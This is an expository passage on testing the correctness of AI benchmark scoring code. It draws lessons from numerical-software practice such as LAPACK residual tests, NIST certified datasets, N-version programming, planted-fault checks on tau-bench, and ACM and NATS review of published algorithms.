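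The 8.3% share for scoring errors is rough, because the language model's labels for causes differed from the researchers' agreed labels on about one issue in ten, which is more than that share. The two researchers had agreed on only 78% of the causes before they discussed them.

Scoring errors had the largest share among harnesses that test a single ability, such as writing correct code or resisting adversarial prompts. Zhao and colleagues report this share as 11.9% in their text and 16.8% in their chart, but it is the highest by either figure. They suggest that specialised scorers have fewer reference implementations to check against.

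One case concerns BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer. For example, a passage might mention a young man and an old man and ask which of them is forgetful. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say, and a model that picks the old man may be relying on a stereotype. The scorer therefore has to recognise which answers mean "unknown". EleutherAI's harness hard-coded the positions of these answers in a list. On a dataset with a different distribution of answers, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without a warning. A scorer that confuses "unknown" with one of the people can count a careful answer as biased, or the reverse. A test on data that fitted the code's assumptions would not have exposed the fault.

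A scoring function in Hugging Face's Evaluate library had a simpler mistake. The function, called mean_iou, should measure how well the region a model marks in an image overlaps the true region:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of pixels the model marks correctly, $FP$ the number it marks wrongly and $FN$ the number it misses. The code left $FP$ out of the denominator, so it computed recall, which does not penalize a model for marking too much of the image. For a model that marks 80 pixels correctly, misses 20 and wrongly marks another 100, the correct score is 80/200, or 0.40, but the faulty formula gives 80/100, or 0.80.

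One user discovered a scoring error by comparing the output with a reference implementation. Another checked summarisation scores from EleutherAI's harness against published papers and found that a bug had pushed the scores close to 1.0. Scores that high should have looked suspicious on their own, because they mean that a model's summaries match the reference summaries almost word for word.

Both reports depended on somebody having an independent result to compare with. People can notice a crash without one, so silent errors are probably under-reported. Suppose a group of harnesses has 1,000 faults that cause crashes and 1,000 that are silent, and users report half of the first kind but only one in 20 of the second. Silent faults would then be half of all the faults but only 50 of the 550 reports, or 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show that silent errors could be a serious problem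 even if their share of reports is as low as 8.3%.

Only 8.8% of harnesses can alert users when a score gets worse from one run to the next, and Zhao and colleagues point out that without such tools some defects never reach the issue tracker. Their counts also ignore severity, so a typo in the documentation and a wrong formula behind a hundred published scores each count as one issue. The sample also leaves out companies' private harnesses, where outside users can't inspect the code or file a report.

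## How are numerical routines tested for correctness, and can scoring code be tested the same way?

People noticed many of these scoring errors only because they had a second result to compare with. Numerical programmers usually don't know the right answer in advance either, so they check routines in other ways. They test whether a routine's answers have properties that every correct answer must have, or compare them with values calculated to many more digits or with the answers of a separately written program. Scorers can be tested in all these ways too, although a tester learns less from a pass or fail verdict than from a number.

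### Residuals and backward error

LAPACK comes with programs that test the library on a user's own machine. To test a routine that solves linear equations, written $Ax = b$, the program generates a problem, calls the routine and computes

$$\frac{\lVert b - Ax \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \, \varepsilon}$$

The numerator is the size of the residual, the amount by which the computed $x$ misses the right-hand side. One way to measure the size of a vector is to add up the absolute values of its entries. The corresponding size of a matrix is the largest such sum among its columns. Machine precision, $\varepsilon$, is the relative error from rounding a single number, about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ in the double-precision arithmetic that most scientific programs use.

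Without $\varepsilon$, the ratio is a backward error, the smallest relative change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. Suppose that adding a matrix $E$ to $A$ makes $x$ exact, so that $(A+E)x = b$. Then $Ex = b - Ax$, and therefore

$$\frac{\lVert E \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert} \ge \frac{\lVert b - Ax \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}$$

Some $E$ always reaches this lower bound. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ expresses the change as a multiple of the rounding error that the computer makes anyway. A ratio near 1 means the routine has solved a problem almost indistinguishable from the one it received.

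Take again the equations $x + y = 2$ and $x + 1.0001y = 2.0001$, and the wrong answer $x = 2$, $y = 0$. Its residual was only 0.0001, which looked excellent. The size of $A$ is 2.0001 and the size of the answer is 2, so the backward error is

$$\frac{0.0001}{2.0001 \times 2} \approx 0.000025$$

Changing one coefficient in the second equation from 1 to 1.00005 would make the answer exact. But 0.000025 is about 225 billion times machine precision. The sample input file in LAPACK's installation guide sets the pass threshold for this ratio at 20, so the routine would fail by a factor of about ten billion.

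The threshold is a convention. LAPACK's *dtest_rfp.in*, an input file for a different group of routines, sets it to 30, and users can choose their own. In the developers' sample output, a test fails with a ratio of 1.14 because somebody had lowered the threshold to 1. Some tests also divide by the size of the matrix to allow for rounding errors building up in larger problems. LAPACK's *DQRT16* (2006), for example, divides by the matrix's larger dimension. People still have to interpret the results. One user's report to LAPACK lists some failures on a Linux machine as "expected" and others as "minor".

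A routine can pass this test and still return a useless answer. If a computer kept only five decimal digits, its machine precision would be 0.00005, and the answer $x = 2$, $y = 0$ would pass with a ratio of 0.5. The routine would have done as well as its arithmetic allowed. But these equations magnify small changes in the input about 40,000 times (their condition number), and $40{,}000 \times 0.000025$ is an error of 100%. LAPACK's test programs also compare $x$ with a known solution, and allow a larger error when the condition number is larger. Both tests check the routine, but neither checks whether the arithmetic is precise enough for the problem.

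The developers also chose matrices that are likely to break a routine. Some have condition numbers close to the limit of what the arithmetic can handle, and others have entries near the largest or smallest numbers the machine can store. A few have a column of zeros, so the equations have no unique solution, and the program checks that the routine returns an error code for them. HAL's harness had no equivalent, and stored a zero for attempts that never reached the scorer.

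### Properties that every scorer should have

A verdict of "pass" can't be substituted back into a task to measure its error, as a numerical solution can be substituted into an equation. But a scorer should satisfy some relations whatever the task is. The benchmark's own reference solution should get full marks, an agent that does nothing should get zero, and rewording an answer without changing its meaning should not change the verdict.

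The reference-solution check is worth running even though it sounds obvious. The scorer for DA-Code, a benchmark of data-science tasks for agents, needed eleven fixes before the benchmark's own reference outputs scored 1.0. Until then, an agent could have submitted exactly the expected output and lost points.

The do-nothing check is needed as well, because a scorer that passes everything would give the reference solution full marks. LAPACK's developers faced the same problem with routines that produce orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Checking that a matrix is orthogonal is easy, but a routine that always returned the same orthogonal matrix would pass. The developers note that the matrix must be the one they wanted, so they also multiply the factors back together and compare the product with the original matrix.

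τ-bench's airline test fails the do-nothing check by design, since an idle agent passes the tasks whose correct solution only looks up information. A test author who ran an empty agent on all 50 tasks would see how many points are available for nothing, and could then change the rule or publish that number next to the score.

Rewording is the most demanding of the three checks, because somebody has to write a second correct answer. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that makes more than 80 benchmarks run in one common format. Its reviewers examined the tasks that were hardest for leading models and rejected about a third as broken. In a task from SWE-bench Pro, the scorer looked for internal labels and log messages that the instructions never mentioned. In CRustBench, where agents translate programs into Rust, the scorer rejected safe and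 correct translations whose function signatures differed from the reference. In both cases the reference solution would have passed because the scorer was built around it, so only a different correct solution could reveal the fault.

Four tasks from another benchmark, GAIA2, had a fault outside the scorer. The scorer waited for simulated events that the adapted version never triggered, so every attempt timed out. A reference solution run through the whole harness should have timed out too, exposing the fault. Passing the solution directly to the scorer would have missed it, and would also have missed HAL's unscored attempts. These checks are therefore most useful when they run from the first prompt to the final percentage.

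Somebody also has to set a threshold for an LLM judge, which may change its verdict on a small share of reworded answers. A specification could allow, say, two changes in 100, but that limit would be as much a convention as LAPACK's threshold of 20.

### Certified values

Some numerical routines have no useful residual. LAPACK's developers explain that no simple ratio can test its routines for estimating condition numbers, and that no other library had comparable code. They test these routines on stored problems with solutions worked out in advance.

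NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)*, released in August 1997, contains 58 datasets for testing statistical software, with certified values for averages and standard deviations, analysis of variance, and linear and nonlinear regression. For the linear problems, NIST wrote simple algorithms and carried 500 digits through every step. Ordinary arithmetic keeps about 16, so rounding could not affect the published digits. In nonlinear regression, a program has to search for the values that fit the data best, and extra digits do not guarantee that it finds them. For these problems, NIST published the best solution available after confirming it with at least two algorithms and two software packages.

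Testers usually report accuracy as the log relative error. If $c$ is the computed value and $t$ is the certified one, then

$$\text{LRE} = -\log_{10}\frac{|c-t|}{|t|}$$

The log relative error (LRE) of an answer is roughly its number of correct digits. In the Misra1a problem, the program fits a curve to 14 observations, and the certified value of the first coefficient is 238.94212918. An answer of 238.94 has an LRE of 5.05. *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2007* (McCullough and Heiser, 2008) reports that Solver, Excel's optimization tool, returned 454.12. The relative error is 0.90, so the LRE is about 0.05, or no correct digits.

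Solver nevertheless reported that it had "converged to the current solution". When McCullough and Heiser switched to its other search method, it returned 500, the value where the search had started. The fit was even worse, but Solver now also reported that it had satisfied all "optimality conditions". With default settings, Solver's answers had no correct digits on more than half of the 27 nonlinear problems. After careful tuning, its answers to 11 problems still had none. McCullough and Heiser could recognise the 16 successes only because they already had the certified answers.

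Excel was an extreme case, but other packages had faults too. In *Assessing the Reliability of Statistical Software*, McCullough (1999) tested SAS, SPSS and S-Plus and found weaknesses in all their random number generators and in several statistical procedures. Publishing such results sometimes led to repairs. The makers of SHAZAM, an econometrics package, improved several algorithms after McCullough tested it. But repairs can go wrong. Microsoft replaced the random number generator in Excel 2003 with one that should have produced numbers between 0 and 1, but McCullough and Wilson (2005), in *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2003*, found that it also produced negative numbers. McCullough and Heiser therefore repeat the tests on every new version.

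Good test data aim at a known weakness. One older set of tests, which the statistician Leland Wilkinson published in 1985, includes the nine whole numbers from 99,999,991 to 99,999,999. Their standard deviation is 2.7386. A tempting formula for its square, the variance, needs only one pass through the data:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\sum x_i^2 - \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum x_i\Big)^2\right)$$

For these numbers, both terms in the bracket are close to $9 \times 10^{16}$ and their true difference is 60. Double-precision numbers of that size are 16 apart, so the subtraction cannot give 60. *Spreadsheets in the Cloud* (McCullough and Yalta, 2013) reports that Google's spreadsheet returned 2.309 for the standard deviation and 1.41 for the correlation of the numbers with themselves, which should be exactly 1. In *How Accurate Are Spreadsheets in the Cloud?*, Higham suspects that the one-pass formula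 caused these errors. A test on the numbers 1 to 9 would not have revealed the problem.

Certified data can have faults too. Stata's developers report that their package got only 4.2 to 4.4 correct digits on three of NIST's analysis-of-variance problems (Stata, 2023). These contain values such as 1,000,000,000,000.4, which a computer stores in double precision as 1,000,000,000,000.40002441. NIST's certified answers are right for the printed data, but an ordinary package works from the slightly different stored values. When the developers multiplied every value by ten, which made them whole numbers that a computer can store exactly, all three results had 15 correct digits. The developers have an interest in blaming the test, but they are right, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

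Test coverage is also limited. Spectroscopy (2025) notes that NIST has certified results for only a few of the simplest statistical algorithms. McCullough and Heiser warn that a version of Excel that passed all their tests might still be unsafe, because they examined only a fraction of its functions.

### Stored outputs with agreed verdicts

The equivalent of a NIST dataset for a scorer is a fixed set of stored outputs, each with a verdict that people have agreed on without using the scorer. Running the scorer on this set is a known-answer test. It needs no new model runs, so a maintainer could repeat it after every change to the code.

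A random sample of real outputs would help estimate the scorer's error rate. Suppose the scorer agrees with all 500 verdicts. A scorer that is wrong on 0.6% of outputs would do this only about 5% of the time, since $0.994^{500} \approx 0.05$, so the true rate is probably lower than that. But the sample could still miss rare faults, so the set should also include outputs chosen to cause trouble, as Wilkinson chose his nine numbers: an empty response, an error message, an answer that hedges between two options, a correct answer in an unusual format, and a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one. Results on these cases shouldn't count toward the estimated error rate, because they weren't chosen at random.

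Adapting NIST's approach to nonlinear problems, two people could judge each output separately, and the set would include only outputs on which their verdicts match. This works for a catalogue number or a database, but less well for safety questions with no agreed right answer.

The lesson of the three faulty datasets also applies to scoring code. A correct scorer will appear to be wrong if people judge a model's complete response but the harness cuts it off before it reaches the scorer. The set therefore has to store exactly the text that the scorer receives.

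An LLM judge that a company hosts can change between tests, as cloud spreadsheets have. McCullough and Yalta could find no version numbers for the three cloud spreadsheets they tested in May 2011. When they repeated the tests in March 2012, some results had improved and others had become worse. Excel's web version now correctly drew a graph that it could not draw before, while Zoho's could no longer do so. Unless the company keeps a fixed version of the judge available, a good result on the stored outputs is reliable only for the day of the test.

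### Separately written programs

If nobody can supply certified values, a tester can compare programs that different people wrote to the same specification. In the largest early experiment of this kind, Hatton and Roberts gave nine commercial seismic data packages the same input and settings. Oil and gas companies use seismic data, which are recorded echoes, to map underground rock. All nine packages were written in Fortran and used the same or similar published algorithms. According to the abstract of their 1994 paper, reprinted in Wilson's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), the disagreement between the results grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

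Hatton's *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* reports that the packages agreed to six significant figures at the start of processing but to only one or two at the end. Reliably positioning a gas well requires three. The disagreement came from undiscovered software faults, some of which had gone unnoticed through many years of use. Ordinary testing had missed them, even though the industry had large sets of test data and better quality control than most. Each time a developer corrected a fault, the packages' results agreed more closely.

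The packages may have been converging on a shared mistake, since nobody could look underground to check and the differences between packages were not random. The comparison was still very good at finding faults, because when two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

A disagreement is easier to trace if the programs also report their intermediate results. Wilson describes a later comparison of software for mapping the sea floor, in which developers shared the results of two early processing stages, which already showed large differences. Developers of two evaluation harnesses could likewise compare the answers extracted for each question before computing a percentage. If both harnesses extract "B" and only one counts it as correct, the fault must be in the scoring rule or the reference answer.

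Separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson ran a million test inputs through 27 versions of a program, which students at two universities had written independently from one specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that more than one failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

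When three programs vote on an answer, shared failures make the result much less reliable. Suppose each program is wrong on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, at least two of them are wrong together on about three inputs in a million. If a tenth of each program's failures are on inputs that all three get wrong, those inputs alone make up 100 in a million.

Comparing two implementations is less likely to reveal a shared failure in scorers than in numerical programs. Two numerical programs that both fail will often return different wrong numbers, so comparing them still reveals an error. Two pass/fail scorers that both misjudge an output must agree, because only one verdict is wrong, such as "fail" for a correct answer. This is another reason to compare the extracted answers as well as the verdicts.

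Cost used to be the main objection to writing several versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun to experiment with producing many versions from one specification. For example, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, and most scorers are far smaller than that.

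A converted program is a poor check on the original, though, because a faithful conversion preserves the original's faults. The model would need to work from the written specification without seeing the existing code. Even then, two programs by the same model may share errors, since its training could lead it to misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice. Using models from different companies, or a model and a person, should help. But different people wrote Knight and Leveson's 27 versions, and the versions still did not fail independently.

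### Planting faults to test the checks

If a scorer passes every check, it may be correct, or the checks may be too weak to find its faults. Software engineers distinguish these cases by deliberately adding a fault and seeing whether the checks detect it. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) did this with the scorer for the airline and retail versions of τ-bench, and with a small artificial benchmark written for the purpose.

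Chen used eight checks. Three compare the scorer's verdict with a known answer. An agent that does nothing, or that says the right words without making the required changes, must fail. The reference solution must pass, and so must an accepted alternative spelling of the right output. The other five concern the simulated environment. Scoring must not alter it, and scoring twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state. The order in which the scorer handles attempts must not matter. If the scorer hits an error, it must restore the environment and report the error. After a session ends, the environment must still hold what the agent left.

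Chen then wrote 21 faulty versions of the scorer, covering seven kinds of fault, and tried each on all three benchmarks, for a total of 63 combinations. Separate tests confirmed that 57 of these behaved differently from the original scorer, and the checks caught 54 of the 57. The checks flagged nothing when no fault had been planted.

| Planted fault | Caught | Check that no other check could replace |
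|---|---|---|
| Scoring alters the environment | 9 of 9 | Do nothing |
| Environment restored only if no error occurs | 9 of 9 | Error during scoring |
| List of actions not restored | 9 of 9 | None |
| Verdict depends on the order of scoring | 9 of 9 | Order of scoring |
| Scorer passes everything | 6 of 9 | Do nothing |
| Scorer ignores the database | 7 of 7 | Do nothing |
| Scorer demands exact wording | 5 of 5 | Alternative spelling |

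The do-nothing check was the most valuable, catching 15 faults that no other check caught. The reference-solution check caught none that the others missed, but that result depends on which faults Chen chose to plant. The eleven fixes to DA-Code are evidence that real scorers do fail the reference-solution check.

Chen also tried simpler checks. Scoring every attempt twice and comparing only the verdicts caught none of the 57 faults, which is consistent with HAL, where repeating an evaluation did not expose its errors. A basic set of known-answer and state checks missed 20 of the faults that the full set caught. On the retail version, the full set took 654 seconds to run and the basic set took 381, a difference of less than five minutes.

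All three misses involved the same fault, once on each benchmark. The fault concealed the scorer's errors, so the check for errors found none and recorded "not applicable". Maintainers should therefore require an explanation for any "not applicable" result.

The eight checks missed another fault because none of them tested for it. τ-bench accepts a required number if it appears anywhere in the agent's reply, even inside a longer number, so a reply of 540 would count when the right answer is 54. Catching this requires a ninth check, which confirms that the scoring code rejects a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one.

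The checks also flagged a real fault in the original τ-bench scorer, which Yangze Liu and another developer had already reported. The scorer runs the reference solution in the agent's environment and leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect the verdict if the harness uses the first one the scorer returns, as τ-bench's own program does. But Chen's harness scored each attempt after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye could pass.

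Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 retail attempts in a clean database. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the correction, the model in first place dropped to third. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be meaningful, but it now trails Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points, a gap that chance does not easily explain. The replay is trustworthy because it reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly. The corrected scores may still be somewhat too high because the correction left the lenient rule for numbers in place.

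The detection rate of 54 out of 57 is much weaker evidence. Chen designed both the faults and the checks, and the airline and retail versions share the same scoring code, so the figure does not predict how many unknown faults the checks would find in another scorer.

The checks could not be used on AppWorld, a separately developed benchmark for agents. They need a correct final state to compare with, but AppWorld creates one only inside its own program, and Chen could not rebuild it from the benchmark's logs. A specification for evaluation harnesses could prevent this by requiring harnesses to let outside testers create a fresh environment, load the reference solution's final state, call the scorer and read what it changed.

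## What did review by a professional society achieve for numerical algorithms?

With the tests described so far, a scorer's author may still choose the cases, run them and report the result. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has published checks of numerical code by people other than its author since the 1960s. Its journal *Communications of the ACM* began printing algorithms in February 1960, and the series, known as the Collected Algorithms, still accepts new ones. The series is the closest precedent for a professional society vetting evaluation code.

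### Readers who typed in the code

The first algorithm in the series was an 18-line routine for numerical integration, and the second was a 10-line root finder (Guthery, 2014, *The First Open Source*). *Mathematical Software Production* (Cowell and Fosdick, 1977) suggests that the main purpose at first was to promote Algol, then a new programming language. By 1966 people had recognised the algorithms as a valuable resource, and ACM published them as a separate collection.

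The journal retyped each routine to put it into the standard printed form of Algol, a step that Hopkins (2010) calls error-prone in *The Collected Algorithms of the ACM*. So even if an author had tested a routine thoroughly, the printed version could differ slightly. Readers had to type the routine in from the page before they could run it, and many of them reported what happened when they did. The journal published these reports as "certifications", which usually recorded that somebody had got the published code to work, and "remarks", which proposed corrections or improvements.

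"Certification of algorithm 20: real exponential integral", which the bibliography dblp lists under 1961, covered a single published routine for a standard mathematical function and took up no more than a page. Checks like this were small but independent, because readers wrote their own test programs and chose their own data. The equivalent for an AI evaluation's scorer would be for someone unconnected with it to run it on outputs they had judged themselves and publish the result.

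Certifications became rarer as programs grew. Few of the first 250 algorithms had more than a few dozen statements, so readers could easily type one in. Typing in a program of several thousand lines would take days, and if it failed, the reader might simply have mistyped something. ACM later distributed the code in machine-readable form, so readers no longer had to type it in, but they also had one less reason to report that a routine worked as printed.

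The journal that took over the series in 1975 still accepts certifications, but almost nobody writes them. *A Complete Bibliography of ACM Transactions on Mathematical Software* (Beebe, 2024) lists only eight titles containing the word "Certification", some of which are about other things, and more than 100 containing "Remark". People evidently still publish corrections when they find a fault, but a report that a program works probably brings its author too little credit to justify the effort.

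### What referees check

The new journal, *ACM Transactions on Mathematical Software*, made refereeing more formal. Before 1975, somebody had at least compiled each program and run it on some of the author's test cases, though Hopkins is unsure whether reviewers or the editor did this. *Trust, but Verify* (Willis, 2020) quotes the 1975 policy, under which each program "will be independently compiled and executed" and some of the author's tests would be repeated.

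Today an author has to submit much more than the program. ACM Transactions on Mathematical Software's *Algorithms Policy* asks for:

- the code, along with any supporting code by other people;
- documentation;
- a short example with its correct results;
- test programs that exercise all the main features, with the expected results;
- a file of commands that builds the package and runs the tests.

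The author must also provide evidence of portability, either successful runs on three combinations of platform and compiler, at least two of them on different hardware, or a check with a tool that detects departures from the language standard. An author could submit a scorer in the same way, together with its known-answer test.

Referees run the author's tests, add some of their own and inspect the code. ACM Transactions on Mathematical Software asks them to comment on usability, structure, portability, completeness and documentation, and gives them more time than for an ordinary paper. The reference BLAS benefited from this process. ACM published the library's routines for multiplying matrices, with their test programs, as Algorithm 679 in 1990.

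The referee's report goes to the author and the editor, so users know that a program passed, but not which extra tests the referee ran or on what machine. Early certifications involved less checking, but anyone could read them.

Hopkins thinks the series was "possibly too lax" because it never required programs to check their input or prescribed how they should report problems during a run. Authors handled errors in different ways, which caused major inconsistencies over the years. Evaluation harnesses also handle crashed and unfinished runs inconsistently, so a society that copied ACM's policy would need to add a rule for them.

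### Three generators that stayed in the collection

A publisher of a commercial library can replace a bad routine in the next release. A journal has no simple way to unpublish one. Hopkins's example is a group of three random number generators from the 1960s, which all work by the rule

$$x_{n+1} = a\,x_n \bmod m$$

The program multiplies the last number by $a$, divides by $m$ and keeps the remainder. Dividing that remainder by $m$ gives an output between 0 and 1.

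Algorithm 133, published in 1962, uses $a = 5$ and $m = 2^{35}$. Any output below 0.2 is therefore followed by exactly five times itself, so 0.003 leads to 0.015, then 0.075, then 0.375. Plotting each output against the next puts more than eight billion points on five parallel lines. A simulation that uses these pairs as random positions in a square would never sample the space between the lines.

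The spectral test measures this kind of pattern. It treats each group of $t$ successive outputs as a point in $t$ dimensions and finds how far apart the lines or planes containing all the points are. The result is a figure $\mu_t$, which is higher when the gaps are smaller. For pairs from these three generators, it works out as

$$\mu_2 = \frac{4\pi(1+a^2)}{m}$$

With $a = 5$ and $m = 2^{35}$, this is about $0.00000001$. Hopkins requires $\mu_2$ to $\mu_6$ all to be above 1, and none of the three generators meets that requirement.

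| Algorithm | $a$ | $m$ | $\mu_2$ | $\mu_3$ | $\mu_4$ | $\mu_5$ | $\mu_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 (1962) | 5 | $2^{35}$ | about $10^{-8}$ | about $10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-6}$ | about $10^{-5}$ |
| 266 (1965) | 3125 | $2^{26}$ | 1.83 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 1.53 | 2.11 |
| 266R (1966) | 125 | $2^{26}$ | about $10^{-3}$ | 0.49 | 2.36 | 0.82 | 5.80 |

Algorithm 133 misses the threshold for pairs by a factor of a hundred million, while Algorithm 266 would pass if the threshold were 0.5. The last row comes from a published remark on Algorithm 266 that changed the multiplier from 3125 to 125. This change made the generator several hundred times worse for pairs, so the system for publishing corrections let through a harmful one.

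Repeating an author's tests would not have revealed any of this, because the fault lies in the choice of $a$ and $m$. Each program can produce exactly the sequence its formula specifies, and a comparison with expected outputs would then find no error. According to Hopkins, people considered all three useful additions when they appeared, and only better analysis later showed how poor they were.

All three are still in the collection, which Hopkins describes as "traps for the unwary". The official code now has warnings in its comments, but like the notices on HAL's leaderboard, they do not reach people who already have a copy. Acceptance in 1962 meant that a program met that year's standards, so a certificate for a scorer should at least state its date and the tests it is based on.

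Labels added later can hide that date. Between 2015 and 2019, the journal gave badges for available and reusable code to nearly 500 algorithm papers published since 1975. Willis reports that it did so retroactively. A program from the 1970s can therefore have the same badge as one from 2019, although by 2019 authors had to submit far more test material.

### Was volunteer refereeing enough?

SHARE, a group for users of IBM computers, had run a library of members' programs without effective review. Cowell and Fosdick write that quality varied so widely that every program became suspect, including the good ones. Attempts to set standards and critique the programs had little success.

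They considered journal refereeing better than this but still "not sufficient to assure a collection of high quality software". Checking a program thoroughly takes a lot of time, and they found it extremely difficult to get good people to do it unpaid. Editors also had limited power to impose a common style because authors had their own rights and opinions. Fosdick knew the system well because he had edited the algorithms for *Communications of the ACM* and written the 1975 policy. But the paper came from Argonne National Laboratory, which coordinated NATS, a funded project to test and certify software, so its view of volunteers was not entirely disinterested.

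Their evidence on use is also fairly weak. From June 1975 to December 1976, ACM received 44 orders for machine-readable copies of 18 algorithms, or fewer than three each. NATS had by then distributed its eigenvalue package to about 450 installations. The low count shows that few people were getting programs directly from ACM, but it is a poor measure of the programs' quality. It covers only the first year and a half of the service and leaves out people who used an algorithm through a commercial library, which Hopkins says was quite common.

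Hopkins, who helped to run the series, is much more positive. He writes that authors regard acceptance as a certification of their code, and that review improves the software "almost without exception". He credits the strict testing rules for the relatively low number of reported errors. But as with AI harnesses, the number may be low partly because nobody has noticed the errors. Hopkins also describes a project to modernise the journal's older Fortran programs, which aimed to remove "a large number of defects" that modern compilers could detect while a program ran. Referees had accepted those programs, although many of the referees had no such tools.

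ACM's series had reached Algorithm 1045 by 2024, outlasting those in *The Computer Journal*, which published 123 algorithms between 1964 and 1987, and *Applied Statistics*, which published 321 between 1968 and 1997. Hopkins attributes its survival mainly to free electronic distribution. *The Computer Journal* never offered its code in machine-readable form, and *Applied Statistics* never did so officially, so their users had to keep typing in the code or find an unofficial copy. The survival of ACM's series is therefore better evidence for the value of making code easy to obtain than for the quality of the refereeing.

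*Numerische Mathematik* planned four handbooks of algorithms but produced only one, on linear algebra. The programs in that volume were translated into Fortran and became the core of EISPACK and LINPACK, two of the most important numerical packages of the 1970s.

Acceptance by ACM certifies only that someone other than the author has run the program and examined the code. Most evaluation scorers have not had even that much review. Neither the defective generators nor the modernisation project supports treating acceptance as assurance that a program is correct.

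### Replicating published results

For forty years this review covered programs submitted as algorithms, but not the computations reported in the journal's research papers. In 2015 the journal introduced a separate check, Replicated Computational Results, for those computations. The launch editorial, *ACM TOMS replicated computational results initiative* (2015), observed that journals rarely confirm computational results independently.

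ACM Transactions on Mathematical Software offers an optional check of computational results, described in *The TOMS Initiative and Policies for Replicated Computational Results (RCR)*. If an author asks for it when submitting a paper, an editor appoints an extra reviewer whose only job is to replicate the results. Unlike ordinary referees, this reviewer is known to the authors and works with them. The reviewer may install the software, use a guest account on the authors' machine or watch the authors repeat the work. If the original machine no longer exists or few people can get access to it, careful records of the original run may be enough.

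A successful paper gets a note on its first page, and the journal publishes the reviewer's report next to it under the reviewer's name. In one such report, Lindquist (2019) describes replicating performance results for a method of solving differential equations. The authors supplied an archive with their software and the scripts that produced the results. Lindquist installed the software on two similar platforms, compared new results with the originals and judged the originals replicable.

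This lets readers see again who checked the work and how, as they could before certifications died out. But the check shows only that the same software gives consistent results. HAL's "Verified" ticks recorded a similar kind of success, and some of the scores beside them were wrong. The journal also expected papers in the early phase to "almost surely succeed", partly to persuade authors to risk taking part, so the note does not show that a paper passed a hard selection.

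Few authors have asked for the designation. Willis found three papers with it in February 2020, and Beebe's bibliography lists six replication reports among roughly 360 items from the launch to July 2024. In *Trust but Verify*, Willis and Stodden (2020) compared the scheme with six others run by journals, associations and a conference. One editor told them that "not many people would voluntarily submit to this just for the hassle alone".

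| Scheme | Must authors take part? | What assessors do | Who assesses | Papers by February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Economic Association | Yes | Try to rerun everything | Paid students | Over 200 |
| *American Journal of Political Science* | Yes | Rerun everything | Paid curators and statisticians | Over 200 |
| *Journal of the American Statistical Association* (applications) | Yes | Inspect materials; rerunning optional | Associate editors | Over 50 |
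| Supercomputing conference | Yes | Inspect materials | Volunteers | Over 50 |
| *Information Systems* | By invitation | Rerun and extend | Peers, who get a publication | Under 5 |
| *Biostatistics* | No | Rerun everything | Associate editor | Under 5 |
| *ACM Transactions on Mathematical Software* | No | Rerun everything | Expert, who gets a publication | Under 5 |

Making a scheme compulsory clearly increases participation. But the two schemes that try to rerun the code for hundreds of papers also pay their assessors, which is consistent with Cowell and Fosdick's doubts about volunteers. The two larger schemes without paid assessors mostly inspect materials rather than rerun code. The immediate shortage at ACM's journal is of willing authors, because reviewers at least get a publication for their work.

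Even the paid schemes tend to check small statistical analyses that a university can afford to rerun. Repeating agent tests on HAL's scale would cost far more, so a society would have to pay for the computing as well as the assessor, or limit itself to re-scoring stored outputs.

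## What did "certified" mean for numerical packages, and what did it cost?

Unlike ACM's volunteer referees, the National Activity to Test Software (NATS) had a budget. In early 1971 the US National Science Foundation gave grants to Argonne National Laboratory, the University of Texas at Austin and Stanford University to produce, certify and support packages of mathematical software. Cowell and Fosdick write that the main aim was to learn how to do this and what it would cost. The trial packages were EISPACK, for eigenvalues, and FUNPACK, for special functions.

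Some of EISPACK's developers may have seen the testing partly as an excuse to get funding. Haigh suggested this in *An interview with W.J. Cody* (2004), and Cody, who wrote most of FUNPACK, thought it might be true.

### From handbook to release

An eigenvalue of a matrix $A$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $z$, called an eigenvector, satisfies $Az = \lambda z$. The EISPACK team started from the Algol programs in the linear algebra handbook that James Wilkinson and Christian Reinsch published in 1971. Few people had an Algol compiler, so the team translated the programs into Fortran. Cleve Moler, one of the developers, recalls in MathWorks' *EISPACK, Matrix Eigensystem Routines* that they took care to keep the programs' structure and numerical properties.

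The team also changed some of the code. *Differences Between the EISPACK Subroutines and the Handbook Algol Procedures*, a chapter of the package's user guide, lists the "correction of several errors" among the changes. Netlib's *EISPACK* adds that the developers restructured calculations to avoid underflow, in which a number becomes too small for the machine to store. They also made the routines check users' claims about their matrices.

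In 1971 the team sent the programs to about two dozen universities and laboratories, hoping that each would write its own tests, but few did. Cody told Haigh that most sites reported only that the programs had compiled, because their staff were busy or lacked the numerical training to write tests. This was a major reason the team wrote more elaborate test programs for the sites to run.
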